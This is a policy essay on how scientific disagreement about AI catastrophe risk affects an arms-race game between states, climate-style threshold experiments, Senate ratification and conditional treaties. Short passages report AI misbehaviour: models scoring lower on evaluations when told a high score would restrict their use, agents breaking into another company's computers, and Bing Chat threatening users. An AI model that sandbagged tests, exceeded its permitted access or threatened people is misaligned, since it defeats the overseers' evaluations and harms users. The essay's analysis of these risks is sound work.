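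Climate change comes close to meeting all three conditions, but that has not been enough to produce the necessary emissions cuts. Governments agree that they should prevent dangerous warming and have said so in treaties. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, they named a limit of 2°C. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the cuts governments then pledged virtually guaranteed that warming would exceed it. Each country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own, so a government that believes in the danger may still be tempted to leave the cuts to others.

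### A race between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows when belief in a danger is enough to overcome such a temptation. Two rival states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each loses 5, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead.

Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 100, whichever state built the AI. The chance of a catastrophe is *p* if one state races and 1.2*p* if both do, since two states in a hurry take more risks than one. The table gives the average result for a state choosing between restraint and racing.

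| | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −10 − 100*p* |
| Race | 10 − 100*p* | −5 − 120*p* |

If its rival shows restraint, a state benefits from racing only if 100*p* is less than 10, so *p* must be below 10%. If its rival races, a state that also races does 5 better in the competition but adds 20*p* to its expected losses from catastrophe, so it benefits from racing if *p* is below 25%. These two figures are the game's decision thresholds.

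| *p* | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −11 |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −23 |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −50 | −53 |

If the risk is 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get a payoff of −11, when both could have had 0 if they had held back. They would race even if both governments believed the 5% figure and each knew that the other did, because the risk is too small to produce restraint.

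At 15%, a state prefers to restrain if the other restrains (0 rather than −5) but to race if the other races (−23 rather than −25). This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 40%, a state prefers to restrain whatever the other does.

A penalty can change the result even if nobody's opinion of the danger changes. Suppose that *p* is 5% and that trade sanctions would lower a lone racer's payoff by 6, from 5 to −1. Mutual restraint would then become stable. Barrett and Dannenberg report that the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer in this way, by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

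### How much a state must trust its rival

In an assurance game, a state has to estimate the chance, *q*, that its rival will show restraint. When *p* is 15%, restraint yields −25(1 − *q*) on average, while racing yields −5*q* − 23(1 − *q*). Restraint is better when 5*q* is greater than 2(1 − *q*), or when *q* is more than 2/7 (about 29%).

A government's decision also depends on which experts it thinks its rival believes. Suppose Washington accepts the 15% estimate but thinks Beijing may have sided with scientists who say 5%. A government that believes 5% will race whatever Washington does. If Washington thinks there is more than a 5/7 chance that Beijing believes 5%, it will race too, despite accepting the higher estimate itself. Beijing may also accept 15% and be misjudging Washington in the same way.

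A state that puts the risk at 15% can doubt its rival a good deal and still restrain, but a state close to the lower threshold cannot. A state that puts the risk at 11% needs to be 74% confident that its rival will restrain, while one that puts it at 20% needs to be only 9% confident. The required confidence also depends on how much a state would lose by restraining alone. If that loss were 50 instead of 10, a state that puts the risk at 15% would need to be 89% confident.

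Even if Washington knew for certain that Beijing fears AI, it might still expect Beijing to race, because Beijing has heard American sceptics and concluded that Washington doesn't share the fear. Washington would then race in response to a race that Beijing intended as self-defence. Each government therefore needs to know that the other believes in the danger, and that the other knows this belief is shared.

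A real difference in belief causes more trouble than a suspected one. If one state puts the risk at 5% and the other at 15%, the first races and the second joins in. If the second instead puts it at 40%, the disagreement hurts it more than its rival, because it holds back alone and expects a payoff of −50 while the rival expects to gain 5.

Published models of the AI race mostly leave this problem out. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025) assume that both countries perceive the benefits and dangers alike, and list differing perceptions as a topic for later work. Their model has the same structure as the worked game. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the shared harm from the added danger, and a coordination game when that harm is greater.

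For example, suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20, and that a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of finishing first instead of 50%. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20 on average. Mutual caution is stable only if the expected loss from catastrophe is above 20. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until countries find ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

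### When a disagreement changes the decision

Disagreement among experts, however wide, changes what a government should do only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold. In the worked game, a state races whether its advisers put the risk at 1% or 5%, and it holds back whether they put it at 30% or 80%, but estimates of 5% and 15% lead to different choices.

The thresholds depend on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with what a state could win.

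| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Racing is always better below | Restraint is always better above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, compared with a gain of 10 from racing alone, an adviser who puts its probability at 5% and one who puts it at 40% would recommend the same policy, despite their eightfold disagreement. If the loss were 10,000, even the sceptics' final estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, 0.12%, would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. A government could therefore reject most of the worried scientists' case and still have a reason to sign an agreement. However, the sceptics' estimate doesn't establish what they would advise, because it covers the whole period to 2100 and doesn't assume a race.

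People who argue that a race is inevitable often assume that states would hold back only if the probability of catastrophe were high, without explaining how they value the outcomes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence fails "unless your P(doom) is well north of 50%". In the essay's model, the threshold for stable mutual restraint is 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

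It is hard to know how a leader would rank these outcomes. The physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which implies an extremely low threshold for acceptable risk. By contrast, a commenter on the essay suggested that a person in power might value winning very highly, seeing superintelligence as a way to avoid ageing and death. The essayist replied that government decision-makers are not taking this into account. Two governments could agree on every probability and still choose differently because their values differ.

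A government can use the thresholds without deciding which expert is right. If it gives equal weight to one adviser's estimate of 1% and another's of 29%, its average estimate is 15%, and it should act as it would on a firm estimate of 15%. It should use the mean of the estimates rather than the median. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5% would put the two states in a prisoner's dilemma and its mean of 16% would put them in an assurance game, although neither figure is conditional on a race.

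### The argument that no state should want to race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They are responding to Americans who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Those Americans assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make racing self-defeating.

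They expect danger at each stage. A nuclear power that foresaw the loss of its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. If the project survived, its builders would have a system strong enough to defeat any army, which would be just as dangerous to them if they lost control of it. Such a decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

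Katzke and Futerman illustrate their conclusion with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1/9 chance that the other will, which is much lower than the 2/7 threshold in the worked game.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control, so even where scientists disagree about misalignment, an official who sides with the sceptics could accept the argument from fear of war alone. But the official would have to believe that superintelligence could be a decisive weapon, and experts dispute that as well. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect AI's effects to spread too slowly for a sudden change in the balance of power.

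Katzke and Futerman also write that a "non-negligible" chance of these disasters would make both states prefer not to build superintelligence. That claim is too strong if one state could still gain by cheating. In the worked game, both states race despite a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is not negligible. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how easily fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. The United States will build superintelligence if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad.

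Verification may be able to supply much of the trust that rival states lack. A large AI project would need huge data centres, which a rival could see, although better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make detection harder. If Washington can observe that Beijing is restraining itself, it does not need to know which scientists Beijing believes. But verification does not help if Beijing considers the risk too small to justify restraint.

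### What the worked game leaves out

In the worked game, two equal states choose once, at the same time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, allow one state to be ahead. They find that the leader may pause because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it could overtake. Two states with identical beliefs about the danger can therefore make opposite choices if the gap between them is large enough.

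Real governments can also change their minds as AI develops. In a version of the RAND model where countries choose again each round until somebody builds artificial general intelligence, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier if a breakthrough in any one round is unlikely, because each country then has more to lose by ending an arrangement that benefits it. If both expect the breakthrough next year, the threat of future retaliation does little to deter them from defecting. Experts who disagree about the speed of progress therefore also disagree about whether continued cooperation is worthwhile.

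Giving mutual restraint a payoff of zero is another simplification, because states that held back would give up medicines and economic growth. Counting that loss would raise the thresholds. States might also prefer to keep building while spending more on safety, a middle option that the game leaves out. The game's percentages are therefore not estimates of the real thresholds.

### Experiments with an uncertain tipping point

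Barrett and Dannenberg tested how people cooperate when they all face a disaster but lack exact information about it. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy poker chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a larger sum. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, though the experimenters did not tell the students that.

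The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, then contributed. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. Some groups knew the exact threshold and loss. Others knew only a range, and a spinning wheel determined the true value after they had contributed.

| Threshold | Loss to each student | Average contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
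| 150 chips | €15 | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when students did not know the threshold. These students proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, and then gave less than half that. About four in five of them broke their pledges, compared with 2% of the students who knew the threshold and so had an interest in keeping theirs.

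Uncertainty about the threshold gives each student a reason to withhold chips. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students have given 135 chips between them, the last student's 15 chips decide whether everybody loses €15. Those chips cost a net €5.25, so it pays to give them. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has promised 200, a student who withholds ten expensive chips saves €9.50 and raises the chance of losing €15 by only ten percentage points, which costs €1.50 on average. Every student has the same incentive, and when they all withhold chips, the group misses the threshold.

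By the same reasoning, cooperation should return once the range is narrow enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put the dividing line at a range of 15.8 chips and tested this prediction with another 500 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made certain of avoiding disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed, even though the range had been narrowed from 100 chips to 20.

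A newer experiment, reported in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found a weaker effect. In it, 750 people played in groups of five over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, half of what a group owned, every group reached it. When the threshold was uncertain but averaged 100, 80% of groups still gave that much. The difference was larger at 150 tokens, with 64% of groups reaching the threshold when they knew it exactly and 28% when they did not.

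Uncertainty about the threshold therefore seems to harm cooperation most when the required sacrifice is large. More than a third of the groups failed to meet the demanding target even when they knew it exactly. These results are a poor sign for a treaty that asks states to give up the most powerful AI systems, though a modest agreement might survive a good deal of scientific doubt. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that people facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than people facing no threshold, which suggests that a vague warning about a catastrophic danger is better than no warning.

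### Which kind of uncertainty AI resembles

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people could lose control of it, which resembles the harmful kind of uncertainty in the experiments. Suppose the danger could begin with any of the next 20 generations of AI models, each equally likely. Building one more generation then adds a 5% chance of catastrophe. If a state counts catastrophe as a loss of 100 and getting ahead as a gain of 10, it will build that generation, because the expected loss is only 5. If the danger must begin within the next five generations, building one more adds a 20% chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is then 20, and the state will stop.

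Scientists would therefore do more for cooperation by estimating more exactly where the danger begins than by describing it more vividly. But the estimate might have to be very exact, as the results for groups that faced a range of 140 to 160 chips suggest. Anyone negotiating a limit on AI would face the same difficulty. A state told that the dangerous level of computing power lies within a hundredfold range will suspect that its rival plans to go slightly beyond whatever limit they agree on.

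Experts also disagree about the damage, for instance over whether a loss of control would mean extinction or a lasting loss of power. The experiments suggest that this disagreement matters little as long as the governments involved all consider the outcome terrible.

These experiments did not test the most public part of the dispute, which is whether there is any serious danger at all. The uncertain loss ranged from €10 to €20, and contributing was worthwhile for a student who expected to lose only €5.25, so a sensible student would have made the same decision anywhere in that range. If some students had believed that the loss was zero, they would have had no reason to buy the expensive chips, and the others would have wondered how many such students were in the group. The finding that uncertainty about the damage was harmless should therefore not be cited as evidence that the disagreement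 between Hinton and LeCun is harmless.

The students in these experiments all received the same information and knew it was correct, so they faced uncertainty but not disagreement. Governments get conflicting estimates and choose whom to trust. The experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is for states to cooperate, though the students played only once, for a few euros, and without the inspections and sanctions available to states. An experiment closer to the AI case would give members of each group different expert reports and let them guess which report the others believed.

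### When not knowing helps states agree

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. The political scientist Oran Young argued that states negotiating lasting rules often cannot tell how the rules will affect them years later. This "veil of uncertainty" gives each state a reason to choose rules it could accept whatever position it ends up in. The economist Charles Kolstad later studied the idea with a model of treaties on cross-border pollution.

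The worked game shows how this might apply to AI. The loss of 5 when both states race could be an average, with the eventual winner gaining 40 and the loser losing 50. While neither knows which it will be, both would prefer an agreement to restrain. If one state learns that it will win, it expects to gain 34 from racing at a 5% risk, which is 40 minus the expected loss from the danger, and it will refuse to sign. Better information has then made agreement impossible, even though nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

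Roussel and colleagues find something similar, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By their formulas, if two equally capable states compete for everything, mutual restraint becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When they double the technological uncertainty, the figure falls to about 0.8. One of the two states always wins in their model, so what they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible works more like uncertainty about who will win. More uncertainty of this kind makes a sprint less likely to change the result.

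This theory does not contradict the experiments, because not knowing who will win is different from not knowing where the danger lies. It offers limited reassurance about disputes over misalignment, since those concern whether everybody might lose. However, some expert disagreement does help to preserve the uncertainty the theory relies on. If specialists can't agree on how fast AI will advance or how much military advantage it will bring, neither government can be sure that it would win a race.

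An agreement that pleases both sides behind the veil is also vulnerable later, because a state that signed without knowing its prospects may want to leave when it finds that it is ahead. At a 5% risk, the states in the example still face a prisoner's dilemma, so they would need inspections or penalties from the start. Negotiators would do best to settle these before a clear leader emerges, though the evidence about misalignment may be weakest at that stage.

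### Winning approval at home

Putnam argues that a government's central decision-makers disagree about the national interest on nearly every important issue, and that a leader in international talks bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. An agreement has to be acceptable both abroad and at home. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed for lack of domestic support.

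Dissenting experts can help to block a treaty's ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote on it, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Suppose that 60 senators accept the estimates of worried scientists and 40 accept those of the sceptics. The treaty fails even though most of the Senate, and perhaps the president, believes in the danger. The spread of expert opinion can therefore matter more for ratification than the average view, because the sceptics have to persuade only just over a third of the chamber.

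Expert disagreement can help block a treaty even if the experts themselves have little influence. A senator who opposes the treaty on behalf of a local chip factory can call a respected scientist, who may be entirely sincere, to testify that the danger is imaginary. Supporters can call Bengio in reply, but disagreement among witnesses favours whoever wants to leave things as they are. The senator would have to defend the factory openly if every scientist gave the same warning.

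*The Ratification Premium* describes how even democratic leaders sometimes get around opponents at home by making deals with other elites. Approval need not involve a formal vote, and according to *Two-Level Games in Foreign Policy Analysis* it can be as informal as a leader's poll ratings. Ministries in a government without competitive elections may also listen to different scientists, though foreigners will find it harder to see which ministry is winning.

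Divisions within governments can even make an international agreement possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam found that each policy already had powerful supporters within the government that adopted it, but that they were in the minority. Foreign pressure helped them prevail. American negotiators invited other governments to press them harder about oil imports. One official in Japan's finance ministry, which had opposed the stimulus, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics".

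Worried scientists could play a similar part if they advised a sceptical government. An offer from Beijing to limit AI development would strengthen the officials in Washington who already wanted limits, and an American offer could do the same in Beijing. Neither government would need its experts to agree, as long as each had a strong faction that believed in the danger. But President Carter was able to lift oil price controls by administrative decision after Congress had resisted, whereas a treaty that had to pass the Senate would give the opposing faction a much better chance to stop it.

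The rival will be watching that contest too, and a treaty that may fail in the Senate is a weak promise. Suppose Beijing expects America to race unless the Senate approves the treaty, and so puts the chance of American restraint at 50%. In the worked game, Beijing will hold back if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, because it then needs only 29% confidence in American restraint. If it puts the risk at 11%, it needs 74% confidence, so it will start racing before the Senate votes.

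## Whether a government needs an agreed probability before it commits

Researchers may still disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe well into the 2030s, so a government that wants to act sooner has to justify it without a probability its experts accept. Bengio thinks it can, but Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too poor to justify restrictions on AI.

### The argument from precaution

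In 2024, after a year of debates, many of them with his friend LeCun, Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, explained why he thought uncertainty called for action. His argument comes down to three premises:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, which nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody has shown that the chance of this is negligible.
3. Society can afford to take precautions.

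Therefore, governments should take precautions while the probability is still uncertain.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but caution can also cause irreversible harm. If a slowdown delays a cancer treatment by five years, patients will die waiting for it. Bengio accepts this harm and would rather find the cure "a bit later" than gamble with everyone's lives. That makes sense if the alternative is extinction, which would kill the patients too, but it is less obvious for smaller accidents that people could recover from.

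Premise 2 proves little by itself, because nobody has shown that the chance of an alien invasion is negligible either, and governments sensibly do not prepare for one. Bengio therefore adds a reason for concern. Companies are racing to build systems smarter than people, and nobody knows how to make such systems behave as intended, so he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. LeCun has compared this concern to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", according to a 2024 article in TIME, although a jet engine failure could not have killed everyone.

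Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the precaution. Bengio argues, plausibly, that there is enough money for research on both AI's capabilities and its safety. A country that halted development would give up far more, especially if it halted alone. Bengio worries that governments will fear a rival's supremacy more than losing control of AI, because they have centuries of experience with war and none with rogue AI. His argument gives governments a good reason to take some precautions, but it doesn't establish how much precaution is justified.

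### Whether any tiny risk would then dictate policy

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because a mistaken unbeliever loses eternal happiness. Critics say the argument from precaution shares a flaw with Pascal's, which is that any probability above zero can justify any policy if the loss is big enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If the loss also includes everyone who might have been born later, a far smaller chance could outweigh almost everything else a government does.

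Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median estimate among researchers in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. He adds that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite, because many outcomes short of extinction would also be unacceptable. If he is right, deciding what to do about AI is like deciding what to do about any other serious risk.

His first reply depends on the survey being accurate. If the true chance is one in a million, the critics' charge applies again. Probabilities that small can't guide policy, because every option carries them. Halting AI might also have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction, perhaps because doctors would lack a system that could have stopped a plague. A government needs some evidence that one danger is greater than the other.

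### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no existing estimate of extinction risk has enough evidence behind it to guide policy. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class, but human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether people can build superintelligence or control it.

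A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed human civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physical laws to extrapolate to large ones. AI progress and politics do not follow such laws.

Forecasters are left with their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think past successes can't justify relying on that either, because a track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

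That calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck cancels out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. No one has a record that long either. The Persuasion Tournament, for example, had produced 38 checkable questions by 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain the probabilities behind its policies. Such an explanation matters most when a policy places a heavy burden on a few people, as when a government stops companies from releasing their models openly.

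But a company that builds superintelligence also acts on a controversial belief that it can control the system, and it exposes everyone else to the danger. The liberal principle does not settle whether the company or the regulator has to justify itself first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase extinction risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

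Another reader argued that even if the forecasts were reliable, a government could not tell whether they already counted the precautions it was considering. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids while ignoring any attempt to deflect them, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product. A government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, since a treaty that halves a 2% risk does more good than one that leaves a 20% risk unchanged.

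The unreliability argument is strong against anyone who claims that a particular P(doom) requires a particular policy. It is weaker against Bengio, who agrees that survey estimates are not enough on their own to drive policy.

### Preparing for many kinds of failure

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study the kind of policies Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from change.

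They favour a range of defences, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. A power company that can restore electricity after an attack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a misaligned AI, so nobody has to agree on which is most likely. They also want to reform institutions, for instance by making drug testing faster so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries.

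Building resilience is a good response when experts disagree about the risk of moderate disasters. It is less adequate for the scenario Bengio fears most, because a society cannot recover from a system that defeats all its defences. People who think that scenario fairly likely will still want limits on development. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule out such limits entirely, and they accept that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time.

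### When waiting helps

The evidence dilemma arises because AI changes faster than governments can study it or legislate. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. A rule written early can regulate the wrong thing. For example, some governments based their rules on the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power after training, which may make those rules less effective.

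Suppose that halting the training of the most advanced models would do a country 10 units of harm and remove the danger completely, while a catastrophe would do it 100. Half the government's advisers put the chance of catastrophe without a halt at 2%, the other half put it at 30%, and the government finds both groups equally credible. Its average estimate is 16%, so carrying on has an expected harm of 16 units, compared with 10 for halting, and halting is better. Waiting can still be worthwhile if it brings useful information.

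But suppose a year of tests would show which group is right. If the risk is 2%, the government carries on, with an expected loss of 2. If it is 30%, the government halts, with a loss of 10. The average loss is 6, so waiting for the tests is better than halting now at a loss of 10.

That changes if a catastrophe could happen during the year. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one before the results arrive if the pessimists are right. The expected loss from waiting is then 19 if they are right and 10.5 on average, slightly more than from an immediate halt. If the tests are inconclusive, the government will have taken that risk without any benefit.

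Delay can also remove options. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them. Treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for clear evidence before negotiating may get its agreement too late for it to help.

The case for waiting can quickly become outdated. Brookings' commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published on 11 July 2025, argued that progress had slowed, general intelligence seemed remote, and there was "still plenty of time" to solve the alignment problem. Later that month an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers. The commentary also found no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research as well as a human technician. By November 2026, Kapoor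 and colleagues reported rapid progress on research tasks with easily checked answers, although expert reviewers had rejected the papers agents wrote in a more open-ended test.

A government that waits for more information will get it only if somebody collects and shares it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident. If governments demand strong evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, they may never get it.

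### How much agreement each commitment needs

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these are cheaper and produce information.

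The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. A commitment is worthwhile if the risk it removes, multiplied by the cost of a catastrophe, exceeds the cost of the commitment. The last two columns give the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the commitment breaks even.

| Commitment | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even if catastrophe costs 1,000 | Break-even if catastrophe costs 10,000 |
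|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Shared testing | 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Compulsory audits of the largest models | 5 | 25% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Halt to frontier training | 100 | 80% | 12.5% | 1.25% |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support every measure except the halt if the loss from a catastrophe is set at 1,000, and should support the halt too if it is set at 10,000. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, who ended at 0.12%, would have reason to accept incident reporting at either figure. Reports would also help with fraud and ordinary software faults, so they are worthwhile even for someone who puts extinction risk at zero.

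Rival states may find that these modest commitments have more drawbacks than the table shows. A detailed incident report can reveal what a country's best models can do, and a shared test can show a rival where those models are weak. Companies may also fear that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that reports would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers, which would be a proper use of evidence.

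Governments have been slow to adopt even the least burdensome measures. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that only the EU had enacted a requirement to report serious AI incidents. Disagreement about extinction can hardly justify the lack of such a requirement in the other six.

### Agreements that wait for evidence

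States that disagree about the danger today might agree on what to do if clear signs of it appeared. In the TIME article, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. A sceptic who expects AI never to get that close gives up little by signing, and a worried scientist gets a halt if the danger proves real.

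Some AI companies already make "if-then commitments" of this kind, promising stronger safeguards if their models become more dangerous. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, they did so without an agreed probability. But each company judged its own model and could still release it. Submitting to a rival's demand for a halt is much harder.

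The main objection is that experts would also dispute the trigger. A limit on computing power is the simplest trigger to check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a limit, for example through export controls or restrictions on the hardware. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Scholefield and colleagues found that the thresholds in proposals for international agreements ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any limit would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

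Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what negotiators care about, but the results are harder to interpret. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, notes that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI's help. Tests for loss of control have a further problem, because models in some experiments scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would restrict their use. A model could therefore stop the treaty from taking effect by doing badly on the test.

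The Existential Risk Observatory would let developers continue if they could show that the annual risk of losing control was below a threshold such as 0.002%, which it gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure for AI, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor identified.

The Observatory would leave the decision to government AI safety institutes. They would probably have split over the hack of Hugging Face, as the UN panel and LeCun did. Negotiators can make such disputes easier to manage by choosing the tests before anyone knows the results and by agreeing on what happens if the institutes are divided. A few cautious experts could block a harmless system if training stops until the institutes agree, while a few sceptics could keep the treaty from ever taking effect if training continues until then.

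## How governments use scientific disagreement to avoid commitments

If a treaty required its members to halt AI training when danger signs appear, a government that did not want to stop could say that its own experts read the signs differently, and it might be telling the truth. Governments have cited scientific disagreement in this way over acid rain and climate change. Enough time has passed for historians to learn a good deal about what officials were thinking in those disputes, but nobody knows as much yet about officials' thinking on AI.

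### Four signs of an excuse

A government uses doubt strategically when it cites scientific disagreement to avoid a commitment that it would reject on other grounds. Outsiders cannot read officials' minds, but four habits should make them suspicious:

1. The government quotes only the scientists on one side.
2. It demands more proof of this danger than of other threats.
3. It calls for more research but does not pay for it.
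4. It keeps its position when the evidence changes.

A government can appear to use scientific disagreement to avoid commitments without intending to. A minister may quote only sceptics because all the ministry's advisers are sceptics. A government may rightly demand less proof of some other threats because they are cheaper to guard against. A parliament may refuse to fund research that a president sincerely wants. And a government may raise its estimate of a danger from 1% to 3% and rightly leave its policy unchanged, because it would act only at 10%.

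To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the governments that cite doubt are using it as an excuse, and each sign appears in 80% of those cases and 40% of the sincere ones. One sign then raises the chance of an excuse from 50% to 67%, two raise it to 80%, and all four raise it to 94%. This calculation assumes the signs are independent, but they seldom are. A sincere government with one badly chosen science adviser could easily show three of them at once.

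Officials can also persuade themselves that the scientists whose conclusions suit them are right. A politician from a coal-mining region may find sceptical scientists more convincing without having weighed the evidence fairly. Leaked documents would not expose this bias, because the politician has not lied.

### Acid rain

In the 1970s, scientists linked the loss of fish in Canadian and New England lakes to sulphur dioxide, much of it from coal-burning power plants in the American Midwest. The gas turns to acid in the air and comes down with rain or snow, often hundreds of kilometres away. In August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a memorandum promising to negotiate an agreement. In February 1982 Canada offered to halve its eastern emissions by 1990 if the United States did the same. Ronald Reagan's administration, which had since taken office, rejected the offer and said scientists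 needed to learn more first.

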